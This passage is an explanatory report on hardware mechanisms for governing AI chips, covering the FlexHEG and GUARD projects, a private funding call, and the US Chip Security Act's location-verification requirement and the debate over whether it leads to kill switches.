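Petrie and Aarne mention an early FlexHEG prototype that measures a chip's power use in fine detail, since different kinds of work may produce different patterns. The US Department of Defense's *Secure Edge* (2025) describes a more conventional project called GUARD, led by the defence company Northrop Grumman. GUARD pairs Nvidia GPUs with a separate security component that checks that the environment is safe before enabling the GPU. The arrangement resembles a guarantee processor, but it protects the owner's data rather than restraining the owner. So Nvidia's involvement is consistent with its objection to switches that work without the user's consent.

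Private funders are also interested. *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, an announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, prioritizes designs that check rules locally and reveal very little. For export controls, it says, a chip should disclose its country but not its precise location.

Location is also the main concern of the Chip Security Act, a US bill against smuggling. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, advanced AI chips would need built-in location verification before export, starting within 180 days. One method is to time a chip's reply to a trusted server. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away. This method needs a secret key that identifies the chip, but no guarantee processor. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has advanced a version of the bill. *Chips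 bills poised for NDAA ride* (Senator Banks's office, July 2026) reported that an amendment to the Senate's annual defence bill would include it.

Supporters and critics disagree about whether the bill would lead to kill switches. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause that bars interpreting the bill as requiring one. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that even mandatory location checks could introduce new flaws. It also notes that the bill orders a study of further mechanisms, which might verify a chip's workload, reduce its performance or switch it off. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a bill can order a study of kill switches without requiring them.

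That study is the part of the bill closest to FlexHEG because it would also cover tamper prevention. The Commerce Department would have a year to finish it and could then require additional mechanisms within another two years.
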